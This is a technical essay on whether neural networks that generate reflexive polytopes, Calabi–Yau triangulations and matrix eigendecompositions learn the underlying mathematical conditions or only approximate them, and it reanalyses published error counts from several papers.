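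Giving every row weight 1 works for the hexagon, but no positive weights work for the near miss. The coordinates of its rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) add up to 0, while those of (−1, 0) and (0, −1) add up to −1, so the coordinates of any weighted sum with positive weights add up to a negative number. The seven-dimensional polytope has a certificate with weight 7 on (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, −1) and weight 1 on the other eight rows.

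The eight-dimensional polytope from the previous section is less obvious, because one of its entries is −4 and none of its rows is free of zeros and negative numbers. Its three long rows, in the order given there, can take the weights 10, 2 and 11. Their weighted sum is

(2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 1)

and each of the eight rows with a single −1 then gets the weight that cancels its column. The edit described there, which adds x₇ to the last inequality, raises the seventh number in this sum from 2 to 13. A larger weight on one row absorbs the change, so the polytope stays bounded, although the same edit destroys its other properties. Boundedness has room for such adjustments, which helps explain why Nødland's one-entry edits destroyed it far less often than smoothness.

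### The cost argument for each property

The weights can be found with a linear program, which searches for numbers that satisfy linear equations and inequalities. If the weighted rows sum to zero, they still do after all the weights are multiplied by the same positive number, so the program can require every weight to be at least 1. Kaibel and Pfetsch note in *Some Algorithmic Problems in Polytope Theory* that one linear program and Gaussian elimination, which here checks that the rows span the space, can determine whether a polyhedron is bounded in polynomial time. A smooth reflexive polytope of dimension d has at most 3d inequalities, so in eight dimensions the program has eight equations and at most 24 unknowns.

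Linear programs of this size are trivial for a computer. Fukuda (2004) described solving one with 100 variables and 100,000 inequalities as very easy on an ordinary workstation, but listing the corners of a polytope of the same size as intractable. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, reports that in November 2026 OpenAI solved the main open question about linear programming, which was whether the number of arithmetic steps can be kept polynomial however many digits the input has. This result makes little difference for matrices whose entries have one or two digits.

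The lattice property is much harder to check in general. According to Kaibel and Pfetsch, deciding from the inequalities whether a polytope has only whole-number corners is coNP-complete, and *0/1 integer programming over polytopes of Chvátal rank one is as hard* (2026) still classifies it that way. One fractional corner proves that the property fails, but most researchers expect that some polytopes with the property have no similarly short proof of it. Smoothness also requires that exactly d edges leave each corner, and deciding whether any corner breaks that rule is NP-complete. Unlike these two properties, boundedness has a short proof whether it holds or fails. For example, a single escape direction proves that a region is unbounded.

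These hardness results concern dimensions that grow without limit. In dimension 8, a program can list all the corners, but 24 inequalities give 735,471 sets of eight that might meet at a corner. A four-layer network is unlikely to do a similar search while generating a polytope. Nødland's argument about the amount of computation required is therefore reasonable for smoothness and the lattice property, but weaker for compactness, which a small calculation can test exactly.

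A generator can also guarantee a bounded region without solving the linear program, by writing a row with a single −1 for every column and then one row whose entries are all positive. Any rows that follow leave the region bounded, because adding inequalities cannot enlarge it. The seven-dimensional example contains exactly these rows. This construction is as easy to produce as the sign pattern, but it is sufficient for boundedness rather than necessary, so a network that had learned to copy it would produce bounded regions for a better reason than the one in the hypothesis. However, the construction does not cover the whole training set, because the eight-dimensional example has no all-positive row.

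### Compactness and the lattice property fail almost independently

Nødland's published counts can be used to test the hypothesis in further ways that he did not try. One test is whether the same outputs tend to lack both compactness and the lattice property. If the network got the geometry right in some outputs and entirely wrong in others, the two failures should often occur together.

Of the transformer's 1,000 outputs, 90.9% were bounded and 83.2% had whole-number corners. If the two properties were independent, about 756 outputs (0.909 × 0.832 × 1,000) would have both, and 755 did. The same calculation predicts 589 for the one-layer LSTM, which produced 590, and 606 for the two-layer LSTM, which produced 613. For the three networks trained on half the data, the predictions are 522, 589 and 773, and the observed numbers are 522, 590 and 772. All six differences are small enough to be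 due to chance.

Independence predicts the results less well for the seven-dimensional polytopes with short corner lists. Nødland does not report how many of those outputs were both bounded and lattice, but every normal output had to be both, so the number of normal outputs is a lower bound. The transformer produced at least 784 outputs that were both, where independence predicts 773. At least 25 of its outputs were therefore neither bounded nor lattice, against an expected 14. The two-layer LSTM had at least 145 such outputs, against an expected 131. In this family, some outputs do seem to be worse on both properties.

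The near-independence of failures in eight dimensions is consistent with the network following separate patterns for separate properties, but does not confirm it. Unbounded regions tend to have fewer corners, and so fewer chances of a fractional one, which may hide a real tendency of bad outputs to fail in several ways. Failures would also be independent if the network had no property-specific patterns and just made occasional errors.

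### Correct polytopes with random slips

Suppose that each output starts as a correct polytope and then suffers a random number of slips, and that each slip does as much damage as one random edit of a real polytope. Suppose also that slips occur independently, like misprints on a page, and that no slip repairs the damage of another. If an output has m slips on average and a single edit preserves some property with probability q, then the share of outputs with that property is

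e^(−m(1 − q))

Of the edited polytopes, 14.7% kept all the properties, and 40.4% of the transformer's outputs were fully valid. Together these give m = 0.906 / 0.853, or about 1.06 slips per output for the transformer. With only m fitted, the formula predicts the count for each property. Each cell below gives the predicted count and then the observed one, out of 1,000.

| Network | Mean slips | Smooth | Compact | Lattice | Normal |
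|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.06 | 440 / 440 | 854 / 909 | 799 / 832 | 684 / 755 |
| Two-layer LSTM | 1.58 | 295 / 304 | 790 / 840 | 717 / 722 | 568 / 613 |
| One-layer LSTM | 1.68 | 272 / 270 | 778 / 827 | 701 / 712 | 547 / 590 |
| Transformer, half the data | 1.19 | 397 / 396 | 837 / 908 | 777 / 851 | 652 / 772 |

The match for smoothness is less impressive than it looks, because an output is fully valid exactly when it is smooth and bounded, so fitting the valid outputs already fixes most of the smooth ones. Only the number of smooth but unbounded outputs is left to predict. The formula gives 36 for the transformer, which equals the observed number, and 35 for the two-layer LSTM, where the observed number is 44.

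Slips can also account for the near-independence of the two failures, unboundedness and fractional corners. Among the 1,000 edited polytopes, 149 were unbounded, 211 had fractional corners and 358 were not normal. All the eight-dimensional network outputs in this format that were bounded lattice polytopes were also normal. If the same is true of the edited polytopes, only two edits broke both properties, compared with about 31 expected under independence. So most slips that break one property leave the other intact, and if such slips occur independently, the two failures will be independent across outputs.

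The formula consistently predicts too many failures. It predicts 146 unbounded outputs for the transformer, which produced 91, and overestimates the number for both LSTMs by about 50. For the transformer trained on half the data, it also predicts far too many failures of the lattice property and normality. The networks' actual errors therefore do less damage than random edits would, at least to boundedness.

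A network that followed the column signs would make fewer errors that break boundedness, so the discrepancy gives some support to Nødland's hypothesis. But it could have other explanations. In the seven-dimensional example, every damaging edit that the sign pattern did not rule out put a −1 where a 0 belonged. A second −1 in such a row is rare in the data, so a network might seldom make that mistake, and this would also keep more of its regions bounded. The network's actual errors may also include changes that the edits did not cover, such as writing −3 for −4 or leaving out a row.

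Validity rates alone therefore cannot distinguish a network that has learned partial patterns from one that has learned a correct structure but makes about one error per matrix. The first hypothesis leaves most of the patterns unspecified, so it predicts no particular rates, while the second comes close to many of the observed rates with a single fitted number. Under plain sampling, an error rate of only about 1% per entry is enough to produce that many errors. The correct structure need not be computed geometry, because a network that copied a sound construction would make the same kind of errors.

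### What the experiment did not measure

The most direct evidence would be the column signs of the transformer's 91 unbounded outputs, which Nødland does not report. If the network enforces the sign pattern, nearly all 91 should fit it and be unbounded only in oblique directions, whereas if the errors are random, a fair number should violate it. In the seven-dimensional example, the share that violated it was 13 out of 49, or about a quarter, though this may differ for other polytopes.

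He also does not report how far the failures lie from valid polytopes. In the slip calculation, harmful slips have a mean of 0.906 per output, so about 37% of all outputs (0.906 × 0.404) should contain exactly one. That is 366 of the transformer's 596 failures, and each of them should become valid when the right entry is changed back. Searching for a single repair would be much quicker than matching an output to the complete list. A matrix like the eight-dimensional example has 155 possible one-entry edits, and trying them all would take just under an hour at the speed of Nødland's checks, about 22 seconds per polytope. The same search would have to be run on matrices that merely obey the known patterns, in case those are often one entry away from a valid polytope too.

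A third missing measurement is the probability that the network gives to a near miss compared with a valid matrix. Suppose the row (−1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) replaces (−1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) in the matrix of the seven-dimensional polytope. A later row can still close the region. If the last row is (1, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 6), the matrix describes the original polytope in different coordinates and has all five properties. With the original last row, (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 6), the region is unbounded. The column signs are the same in both cases, so tracking only signs would not lead the network to favour the 2 after the altered row. If the network tracked the escape direction, it would give the 2 a higher probability there than after the original row.

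## Triangulations that define Calabi–Yau manifolds

In *Transforming Calabi-Yau Constructions* (2025), Yip, Arnal and colleagues trained a transformer, CYTransformer, to triangulate four-dimensional reflexive polytopes (those whose duals also have whole-number corners). Nødland's earlier networks had to produce the polytope, but CYTransformer is given it. A triangulation divides the polytope into simplices, the higher-dimensional counterparts of triangles, and here it must also be fine, regular and star. During training, the models almost never produced triangulations that met only some of these conditions, and Yip and colleagues conclude that the models learned the whole target at once.

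The triangulations matter to string theory, which needs six extra dimensions of space that are too small to detect. *Machine Learning for Calabi–Yau Geometry and Heterotic Compactification* (Jejjala and Mayorga Peña, 2026) describes Calabi–Yau manifolds as a rich class of candidate shapes for these dimensions. They are compact (finite in extent and without an edge) and have a Kähler structure, which ties distances to complex-number coordinates. Victor Batyrev's construction turns each fine, regular, star triangulation of a four-dimensional reflexive polytope into a smooth Calabi–Yau manifold. There are 473,800,776 such polytopes. *Calabi-Yau Threefolds from Vex Triangulations* (MacFadden and Sheridan, 2025) gives an upper limit of 10⁹²⁸ on the number of triangulations, so researchers have to sample them.

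### Fine, regular and star

The simplices of a triangulation fill the polytope, and any two are either disjoint or meet in a common face. Each corner of a simplex is either the origin or an integer point on the polytope's boundary that is not strictly inside a three-dimensional facet.

A triangulation is star if every simplex has the origin as a corner. Extending the simplices outwards from the origin then gives cones that cover every direction, which makes the resulting space compact. A triangulation is fine if it uses every point in the set. Using every point removes enough singularities from this space for the Calabi–Yau manifold inside it to be smooth.

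A triangulation is regular if it comes from a set of heights, one for each point. Each height lifts its point into an extra dimension, and the lower faces of the lifted points' convex hull, projected back down, are the simplices. Regularity makes the surrounding space projective, and the Calabi–Yau manifold inherits its Kähler structure from that space (*Generating Triangulations and Fibrations with Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

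Together, the three conditions guarantee a smooth Calabi–Yau manifold, but they are not necessary. MacFadden and Sheridan prove that "vex triangulations" also give smooth ones. A vex triangulation is a set of cones that uses every point, comes from heights and covers every direction once, but its simplices do not fit the polytope's boundary.

### Local checks and a shared set of heights

Anyone can tell from a list of simplices whether each contains the origin and whether the list uses every point. Checking that neighbouring simplices match is also local, because it means checking that each face containing the origin belongs to exactly two simplices, one on either side.

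Cones can have matching neighbours and still cover every direction more than once. In the hexagon from the polytope experiment, joining the origin to (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) makes three triangles, and joining it to the other three corners makes three more. Every line from the origin to a corner has one triangle on each side, and the six triangles use every corner, but their cones cover the plane twice. When all the neighbours match, every direction lies in the same number of cones, so counting the cones that contain one typical direction shows whether they cover every direction only once. These triangles also fail a local test, because their outer edges cut through the hexagon instead of lying on its boundary.

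Regularity is harder to see. In a square, the diagonal between two opposite corners appears on the lower side if their heights add up to less than the heights of the other two. Each pair of neighbouring simplices gives a similar inequality, and a single set of heights has to satisfy them all. Six points in the plane are enough for this to fail:

A = (4, 0), B = (0, 4), C = (0, 0), a = (2, 1), b = (1, 2), c = (1, 1)

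The small triangle abc lies inside ABC, with parallel sides a quarter as long. The gap between them consists of three four-sided strips, and each strip needs a diagonal. Drawing the diagonals Ab, Bc and Ca gives a fine triangulation of the six points. It requires heights h with

h(A) + 4h(b) < h(B) + 4h(a)

h(B) + 4h(c) < h(C) + 4h(b)

h(C) + 4h(a) < h(A) + 4h(c)

Any two of these inequalities can hold together, but adding all three gives the same total on both sides. So no heights satisfy them all, and the triangulation is irregular. For any triangulation, a linear program can find either suitable heights, which prove it is regular, or a contradictory sum like this one, which proves it is irregular.

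Whether a triangulation is regular depends on the sizes of the coefficients as well as their signs. *Sampling Triangulations and Calabi-Yau Threefolds with Autoregressive GNNs* (MacFadden, 2026) cites two triangulations that have the same neighbour relations and the same signs in every inequality, but only one is regular. A network that tracked only signs could not distinguish them, just as column signs alone could not determine whether a polytope was bounded.

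Joining regular triangulations can also produce an irregular one. *Further Bounding the Kreuzer-Skarke Landscape* (2026) gives an example in which two regular triangulations of a 2 × 4 rectangle form an irregular triangulation of a 4 × 4 square. Altman, Gray and colleagues (2014) assembled triangulations from separately triangulated parts in *A Calabi-Yau Database*, so they tested for regularity each time they joined two parts, as well as checking that the parts matched.

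### One token per simplex

CYTransformer takes as input the coordinates of the polytope's points, excluding the origin, and outputs one token per simplex. Each token specifies four corners of the simplex, and the fifth is always the origin. A polytope with nine points besides the origin has 126 possible simplices. Yip and colleagues give an example of a valid triangulation that uses 21 of them. There are about 4 × 10²³ ways to choose 21 simplices from 126, but a polytope of this size has only about 11 valid triangulations on average.

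With this encoding, any output that is a triangulation is a star triangulation. The encoding enforces no other property, so the model may write simplices that overlap or leave gaps.

A token's meaning depends on the order of the points, because token 0 always stands for the first four points in the list. Yip and colleagues therefore shuffled the points every time they used a training example and renumbered the tokens to match. They also shuffled the simplices, whose order has no meaning. *Generating Special Triangulations with Transformers* (Arnal, Yip and colleagues, 2026), a later account of the machine learning, reports that leaving out either kind of shuffling severely harmed learning. It gives the model's size as about 120 million weights. The 2025 paper gives 20 million, which is too few for the layers it describes.

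The researchers trained a separate model for each number of points. They tested each one on polytopes that were not in its training set, so it could not succeed by recalling triangulations of the same polytope. The software package CYTools, described in *CYTools* (2022), supplied the training examples and checked every output.

### Results on unseen polytopes

To track progress during training, Yip and colleagues had each model write 40 candidate triangulations for each of 40 unseen polytopes. The best models produced up to 1,100 distinct valid triangulations among these 1,600 candidates. This count excludes repeats, so at least about 69% of the candidates were valid in the best case.

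The validity rate, averaged over 200 test polytopes, stayed almost constant as the model produced more candidates, because each candidate is a fresh draw from the same distribution. The number of new triangulations per attempt fell as the model began to repeat earlier ones.

Performance varied widely between polytopes. For most, the model soon found a large share of all valid triangulations. For one polytope with ten points besides the origin, it found none. If it used its full budget of 20,000 attempts, its validity rate there is probably below 0.015%. Yip and colleagues suggest that this polytope's geometry may be unusual or its triangulations especially complex, but they did not investigate.

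They compared the model with the "fast sampler" in CYTools, which involves no learning. It takes each point's squared distance from the origin, adds random noise and uses the results as heights, so the triangulation is regular by construction. The sampler repeats this until the triangulation is fine, then lowers the origin's height far enough to make it star.

With 20,000 attempts per polytope, the fast sampler found a larger share of the valid triangulations than CYTransformer for polytopes with nine or ten points besides the origin. The two methods were about equal at eleven points, and CYTransformer was clearly ahead at twelve. The fast sampler stays close to its starting heights, while the transformer's outputs were spread much like the full set of valid triangulations. But each attempt takes the transformer more computation, so the comparison by number of attempts favours it. At twelve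 points, combining the methods recovered more valid triangulations than the transformer did alone. The transformer made the first 2,000 or more attempts, and the fast sampler then explored around the triangulations it had found.

### Retraining on checked outputs

The model can generate more of its own training data because CYTools can check whether a triangulation is valid. Yip and colleagues started with 8,000 polytopes and only five triangulations of each. After every 50,000 training steps, the model generated 480 candidate triangulations for each training polytope, and the valid ones were added to the training set. This raised the average number of distinct triangulations found on test polytopes by about 25%, but the gains stopped after the first round of retraining.

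Arnal and colleagues later tried larger polytopes, again starting from at most five triangulations per polytope. The retrained models found up to 229% more triangulations than models trained only on the starting data. In the most complex cases, they still did worse than models trained on much larger datasets, mainly because they failed on some of the test polytopes. Arnal and colleagues suspect that some polytopes need a minimum amount of starting data.

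This limit is built into the procedure, because the checker affects training only by selecting which successes to add. If the model generates no valid triangulation for a polytope, that polytope adds nothing to the training set, however many candidates the checker examines. The procedure discards failures, so the model still never learns from near misses.

### Did the models learn the conditions together?

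Yip and colleagues also counted outputs that were triangulations but lacked some of the properties of a fine, regular, star triangulation (FRST). The number of these stayed negligible throughout training, and they infer that models "directly learn the FRSTs distribution". Arnal and colleagues repeat the observation and contrast it with "progressively satisfying finer constraints". The inference depends on how easily a model could produce a triangulation with only some of the properties.

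No output could be a triangulation without being star, because the encoding puts the origin in every simplex.

Fineness, which requires a triangulation to use every point, is not much easier to violate. Every triangulation uses all the polytope's corners, so it can leave out only the other points. In the nine-point example that Yip and colleagues print, eight of the points are corners. The ninth, (0, 0, −1, 0), lies halfway between the corners (1, −1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, −1, 0). To leave it out, the model would have to avoid every simplex with it as a vertex and fill the gap with others, although all its training examples for such polytopes use every point.

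The important number for regularity is the share of fine star triangulations that are regular. Neither paper reports this share for its four-dimensional polytopes, but counts exist for polygons. MacFadden reports 408,826 fine triangulations of the triangle with corners (0, 0), (0, 4) and (6, 0), of which 3,120 (0.8%) are irregular. For a 4 × 4 square, 0.2% are irregular. According to *Further Bounding the Kreuzer-Skarke Landscape*, every fine triangulation of a rectangle of width 1 or 2 is regular.

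If the share of fine star triangulations that are irregular were similar in four dimensions, a model that wrote fine star triangulations and ignored regularity would produce only about two to eight irregular ones alongside 1,100 valid ones, which Yip and colleagues could reasonably call negligible. Irregular triangulations may be more common in four dimensions, so this does not prove that the models produced regular triangulations without learning regularity. But without the four-dimensional share, their observation is not evidence that the models learned it.

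The difficult step is turning a collection of simplices into any triangulation at all, and counting only complete triangulations hides gradual progress towards it. In Nødland's experiment, a polytope with one wrong entry often kept most of its properties, but one wrong simplex usually leaves a gap or an overlap, so the output is no longer a triangulation. If each of 30 simplices is right with probability 0.90, independently of the others, only 4% of the lists are entirely right, compared with 55% at a probability of 0.98. A model that slowly improved at matching neighbours would therefore seem to learn to meet all the conditions at once. Counting the matched faces in failed outputs during training would reveal the gradual improvement.

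Arnal and colleagues describe a training run in which the number of valid triangulations rose sharply after about 500,000 steps, with no matching change in the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Another run had almost no valid outputs, although its loss on test data was close to that of the best run. They say they cannot fully explain these cases. Shuffling the simplices probably contributes. A set of 21 simplices can be written in 21! orders, so even a perfect model could not be sure which simplex comes next. This unavoidable uncertainty makes up a large part of the loss and can mask the small differences in accuracy that decide whether a whole list is valid.

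The tokens do not guarantee that the simplices fit the polytope's boundary, because they can also express vex triangulations, which are common. MacFadden and Sheridan count these by h¹¹, a number that physicists use to classify Calabi–Yau manifolds. For CYTransformer's polytopes, h¹¹ is four less than the number of points besides the origin. Of all the sets of cones that use every point and come from heights, 80,570 of 137,620 are vex at h¹¹ = 5, and 16,014,955 of 22,089,147 at h¹¹ = 7. A model that chose each of these sets with equal probability would therefore write a valid triangulation about 41% of the time at h¹¹ = 5 and 27% at h¹¹ = 7. These percentages are only a rough guide because they pool all polytopes, but the best models' 69% is well above them.

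CYTransformer has therefore learned something about the boundary of polytopes it has not seen. However, this requirement can be checked one simplex at a time, because the four outer points of each simplex must lie on the same facet. If most fine star triangulations are regular, a model that followed this rule and matched neighbours accurately could achieve a high validity rate without representing heights.

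### A sampler that cannot overlap its triangles

MacFadden's dualGNN builds some of the conditions into the sampling procedure. It triangulates polygons using a graph neural network, which passes numerical messages along the connections of a graph. Each node stands for a triangle that contains no whole-number points except its corners. Each connection joins two triangles that can lie side by side and carries the coefficients of their height inequality. At every step, the network gives each available triangle a probability, and the sampler draws one triangle and removes every other triangle that overlaps it.

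Every finished output is a fine triangulation, whatever the network has learned. In the plane, any uncovered region can be divided into suitable triangles using the existing points. Every partial output can therefore be completed, so the sampler does not have to identify those that can, as sequence models generally do. This guarantee fails in higher dimensions. Even in three dimensions, some solids cannot be divided into simplices without adding new vertices.

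Training rewarded regular triangulations and penalised irregular ones, but on four polygons with 40 points each, an average of about 0.6% of the outputs were still irregular. Nobody knows how common irregular triangulations are for these polygons, so the low rate could again be largely due to their rarity among all triangulations.

MacFadden provides better evidence that networks can detect regularity. A version of dualGNN was trained to classify complete triangulations of the triangle that has 3,120 irregular triangulations. It was more than 99% accurate on both regular and irregular unseen triangulations, whereas always guessing "regular" would have misclassified every irregular one. But this network received the coefficients of the height inequalities as input, and it judged finished triangulations. During sampling, dualGNN has to avoid choices that could make the inequalities contradictory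 once later triangles are added.

In another experiment, MacFadden trained a transformer on 679 irregular triangulations of the 4 × 4 square. More than 95% of its outputs were distinct irregular triangulations, although only about 0.2% of all fine triangulations of the square are irregular. This transformer did not receive the inequalities, so it must have learned some pattern closely linked to irregularity.

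That pattern could be much simpler than a test for heights. Three diagonals were enough to make the six-point example irregular, and any larger triangulation that contains the same triangles has the same contradiction. A transformer could therefore produce irregular triangulations by copying a contradictory group of triangles from its training data and varying the rest. Regular triangulations are harder to generate because they can't contain a contradictory group anywhere. Checking whether the outputs reuse such groups from the 679 examples would help separate these explanations.

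For Calabi–Yau manifolds, dualGNN only has to propose triangulations of the polytope's two-dimensional faces, because fine, regular, star triangulations that agree on those faces give equivalent manifolds. *The DNA of Calabi-Yau Hypersurfaces* (2024) reports that only 9.55% of the valid triangulations with h¹¹ up to 7 remain if those that agree on these faces count as one. *Efficient Algorithm for Generating Homotopy Inequivalent Calabi-Yaus* (MacFadden, 2023) introduced an algorithm that takes a triangulation of each two-dimensional face and searches for one set of heights that produces them all. It returns a complete valid triangulation or a proof that none exists, so the algorithm, rather than the network, ensures that the four-dimensional result is regular.

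With this division of labour, dualGNN found more inequivalent triangulations than CYTransformer for the same number of samples at every size MacFadden compared, up to h¹¹ = 10. He attributes the advantage mainly to working with two-dimensional faces rather than to a better network. dualGNN has about 92,000 weights, and with the algorithm it produced 10,000 valid triangulations of a polytope with h¹¹ = 86.

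## Wrong eigenvectors that keep some of the right properties

A triangulation is either valid or not, but a numerical answer can be wrong by varying amounts, so a network's numerical errors are more informative. In *Linear algebra with transformers* (2021), Charton trained transformers to decompose symmetric matrices into eigenvalues and eigenvectors, then examined the wrong outputs. Almost all of them had correct eigenvalues and vectors of the correct length, but the vectors were not perpendicular to one another, as eigenvectors in this decomposition should be. His follow-up, *What is my math transformer doing?* (2022), argues that such networks remain "roughly right" when they fail.

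### Four conditions on a decomposition

A matrix turns vectors into other vectors. An eigenvector is one that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. For example, the matrix A with rows (21, 12) and (12, 14) turns (0.8, 0.6) into (24, 18), which is 30 times the original vector, and (−0.6, 0.8) into (−3, 4), which is 5 times the original, so its eigenvalues are 30 and 5. A is symmetric, meaning that swapping its rows and columns leaves it unchanged, and every symmetric matrix has a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to one another.

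In a correct decomposition, the eigenvalues are right, each vector has length 1, and any two vectors are orthogonal, so their dot product is 0. The eigenvalues and vectors together must also give back A. Its entry in row i and column j is the sum, over all the eigenvectors v, of the eigenvalue times vᵢ times vⱼ. The top right entry, for instance, is

30 × 0.8 × 0.6 + 5 × (−0.6) × 0.8 = 12

Checking the length of each vector and the orthogonality of each pair doesn't require knowing A. The eigenvalues depend on the whole of A, but they can be right even when the vectors are wrong. Only reconstructing A from the eigenvalues and vectors tests whether the vectors are right for A.

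Suppose a network drops the minus sign and writes the second vector as (0.6, 0.8). The eigenvalues are still right and both vectors have length 1, but their dot product is 0.96, and the top right entry of the matrix becomes 16.8. Orthogonal vectors can also fail to reconstruct the matrix. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have length 1 and are orthogonal, but with the eigenvalues 30 and 5 they give the matrix with rows (30, 0) and (0, 5).

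### What survived in the wrong outputs

Charton generated random symmetric 5 × 5 matrices with entries between −10 and 10, decomposed them with standard software and rounded all numbers to three significant digits. The network had six layers to read the matrix and one to write the answer. It wrote each number as three tokens, for the sign, the digits and the exponent. Charton trained it only to match the reference tokens, with no separate objective for the eigenvectors' length or orthogonality.

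To score an output, Charton put the vectors in the columns of a matrix H and computed HᵀAH, which should have the eigenvalues on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. He accepted the output if the total error was below 5% of the total size of the eigenvalues. On 10,000 new matrices, 91.1% of the outputs passed. According to *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (2026), 92% passed in the 2022 paper, and 99% of the outputs there had eigenvalues within 1% of the right values. The table gives the results of the earlier test.

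| Property | Share of outputs |
|---|---|
| Decomposition correct within 5% | 91.1% |
| Eigenvalues within 5% | 100% |
| Eigenvalues within 0.5% | 99.4% |
| All lengths within 5% of 1 | 99.9% |
| All lengths within 1% of 1 | 99.2% |
| Dot products of successive vectors within 0.05 of 0 | 93.6% |
| Dot products of successive vectors within 0.01 of 0 | 85.1% |

These percentages cover all outputs, but we can use them to calculate minimum counts for the 890 failures. Even if every output with an eigenvalue error above 0.5% was a failure, at least 830 failures had errors no larger than that. By the same reasoning, at least 880 failures had all their lengths within 5% of 1.

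Charton measured overall orthogonality with the condition number of H, which is the largest factor by which H stretches any vector divided by the smallest. It equals 1 if the columns are orthogonal and have length 1. For two vectors of length 1 with dot product c, it is √((1 + c)/(1 − c)), so it is 7 for the example above with the dropped minus sign. A condition number of 1.04 corresponds to a dot product of 0.04, or an angle just under 88°.

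The condition number was below 1.035 for 98% of the correct outputs and above 1.04 for 98% of the wrong ones. So only about 0.2% of the outputs below 1.04 were wrong, compared with 8.9% of all outputs.

### Separate conditions or approximation error

The network may have learned separate necessary conditions, in which case it would produce the right eigenvalues and vectors of length 1, but not the right relationship between the vectors. Alternatively, it may approximate the right computation, with numerical errors that first violate the condition most sensitive to them.

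One half of the condition-number rule, that correct outputs are orthogonal, follows from algebra. If vectors of length 1 and the true eigenvalues reconstruct an invertible matrix exactly, the box spanned by the vectors must have volume 1 for the determinants to match, which is possible only if its edges are perpendicular. The other half, that orthogonal outputs are correct, is an empirical finding, because orthogonal vectors can point in entirely the wrong directions, like (1, 0) and (0, 1) above. Charton's network almost never wrote such an output, so it must have obtained the directions from the input matrix, which a network that matched only eigenvalues and lengths would not do.

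The failures were far from arbitrary. At least 250 of the 890 had all four dot products of successive vectors within 0.05 of 0, which would happen with random vectors of length 1 in five dimensions about 3 times in 100,000. At least 460 failures also reconstructed A to within 5%. This test is lenient, though, because errors in a vector barely affect the reconstruction when its eigenvalue is small. For example, the matrix with rows (17, 12) and (12, 10) has the same eigenvectors as A, with eigenvalues 26 and 1, and the vectors with the dropped minus sign reconstruct it to within 4%.

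Accuracy also rose with the tolerance much as one would expect from numerical error, from 1.4% at a tolerance of 0.5% to 45.2% at 1% and 82.1% at 2%. But it was still only 95.6% at a tolerance of 25%, so about half the failures were off by more than 25%, and calling them "roughly right" overstates how accurate they were.

The eigenvalues should indeed be the last thing to go wrong. The Bauer–Fike theorem, which *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability* (2026) states in general form, implies that a small change to a symmetric matrix moves its eigenvalues by no more than the size of the change. But such a change can greatly alter the eigenvectors when two eigenvalues are close, as *Modified CNN-Learned Surrogate Covariance With Krylov/Lanczos Subspace for DoA Estimation* (2026) explains. For example, the matrix with rows (1.01, 0) and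 (0, 0.99) has eigenvectors along the axes. Changing both zeros to 0.01 turns the eigenvectors by 22.5° but moves the eigenvalues by only about 0.004.

This change turns both eigenvectors together, so they stay orthogonal. They stop being orthogonal only if they turn by different amounts, as they might if the network approximated each one separately. Lengths were off by more than 5% in only 0.1% of outputs, while a dot product was off by more than 0.05 in 6.4%. Random errors in the coefficients would not explain these results, because they would change lengths and dot products by similar amounts. A small error e in a vector v changes its length by about v·e and its dot product with another vector w by w·e.

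The network's errors therefore mostly changed the vectors' directions, not their lengths. A learned rule about length would have this effect, but so would a standard algorithm called the power method. It repeatedly multiplies a starting vector by the matrix and rescales it to length 1, until the vector converges to the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value. It then removes that eigenvector's contribution from the matrix and starts again. Rescaling keeps every length right, but orthogonality depends on how accurate each vector is, and convergence is slow when eigenvalues are close.

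*Learning Spectral Methods by Transformers* (He, Cao and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer with suitable weights can approximate the power method, with an error bound that grows as the eigenvalues get closer together. The construction needs more than 21 layers for five eigenvectors, and Charton's network had seven layers, so it can't have been using that construction.

He and colleagues also trained a 12-layer transformer to predict four eigenvectors. The average cosine similarity to the correct eigenvector (1 is a perfect match) fell from 0.95 for the first to 0.86, 0.73 and 0.45 for the others. This decline is consistent with a calculation in which errors accumulate from one vector to the next. But part of it may come from arbitrary signs, because an eigenvector is still correct when all its signs are reversed, yet cosine similarity gives the reversed vector −1, the worst possible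 score.

Charton's results rule out the possibility that the network matches only eigenvalues and vector lengths. They do not show whether the network fails because it lacks a way of coordinating the vectors or because it approximates each one too roughly, since sufficiently accurate eigenvectors would be orthogonal without any coordination. If approximation error is the cause, failures should be concentrated among matrices with two close eigenvalues, but Charton does not break failures down by eigenvalue spacing.

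Other evidence suggests that the correct eigenvalues do not come from a general method. Doubling a matrix doubles its eigenvalues, so a general method should not depend much on scale. Charton trained another network to predict only eigenvalues. It was nearly always accurate on matrices like those in its training data, but its accuracy fell to 26% on matrices whose entries were 10% more spread out, and to 0% on matrices whose entries had a fifth of the original spread. A network trained on matrices with a different distribution of eigenvalues was at least 94% accurate on every test set, so a transformer can learn something more general from suitable data.

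### Matrix inversion

The inverse of a matrix M is the matrix P for which PM is the identity, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The inverse is unique, so an output P can be scored either by how close PM is to the identity or by how close P is to the true inverse. With a tolerance of 5%, Charton's network for 5 × 5 matrices passed the first test in 89.6% of cases and the second in 98.2%. So at least about 83% of the outputs that failed the first test were within 5% of the true inverse.

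The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1.1) has an inverse with rows (11, −10) and (−10, 10). If a network writes 11.1 instead of 11, an error of less than 1%, the first row of the inverse times the matrix becomes (1.1, 0.1) instead of (1, 0). The matrix's condition number, about 42, limits how much such errors can grow.

In Charton's test, 98% of the correct outputs came from matrices with condition numbers below 51.5, and 98% of the failures came from matrices with higher condition numbers. A user could therefore predict most failures from the input's condition number before running the network. These percentages imply that about 12% of the test matrices had condition numbers above 51.5. The training matrices came from the same distribution, so the network saw plenty of such examples, and rarity alone probably doesn't explain the failures.

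Inversion therefore supports the approximation reading much more strongly than eigenvectors do. Charton goes further and attributes the failures to mathematical limits that "apply to every numerical algorithm", but this is true only of algorithms with similar precision. With a condition number of 51.5, ordinary software loses fewer than two of its roughly 16 decimal digits, which hardly matters. Established methods do run into the same trouble at lower precision. In *Stochastic optimization methods through statistical whitening* (2026), the Newton–Schulz inversion method left an error of about 0.08 in 32-bit arithmetic and about 0.000000002 in 64-bit arithmetic, with the same matrix and number of steps.

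### Recent work on learned matrix algorithms

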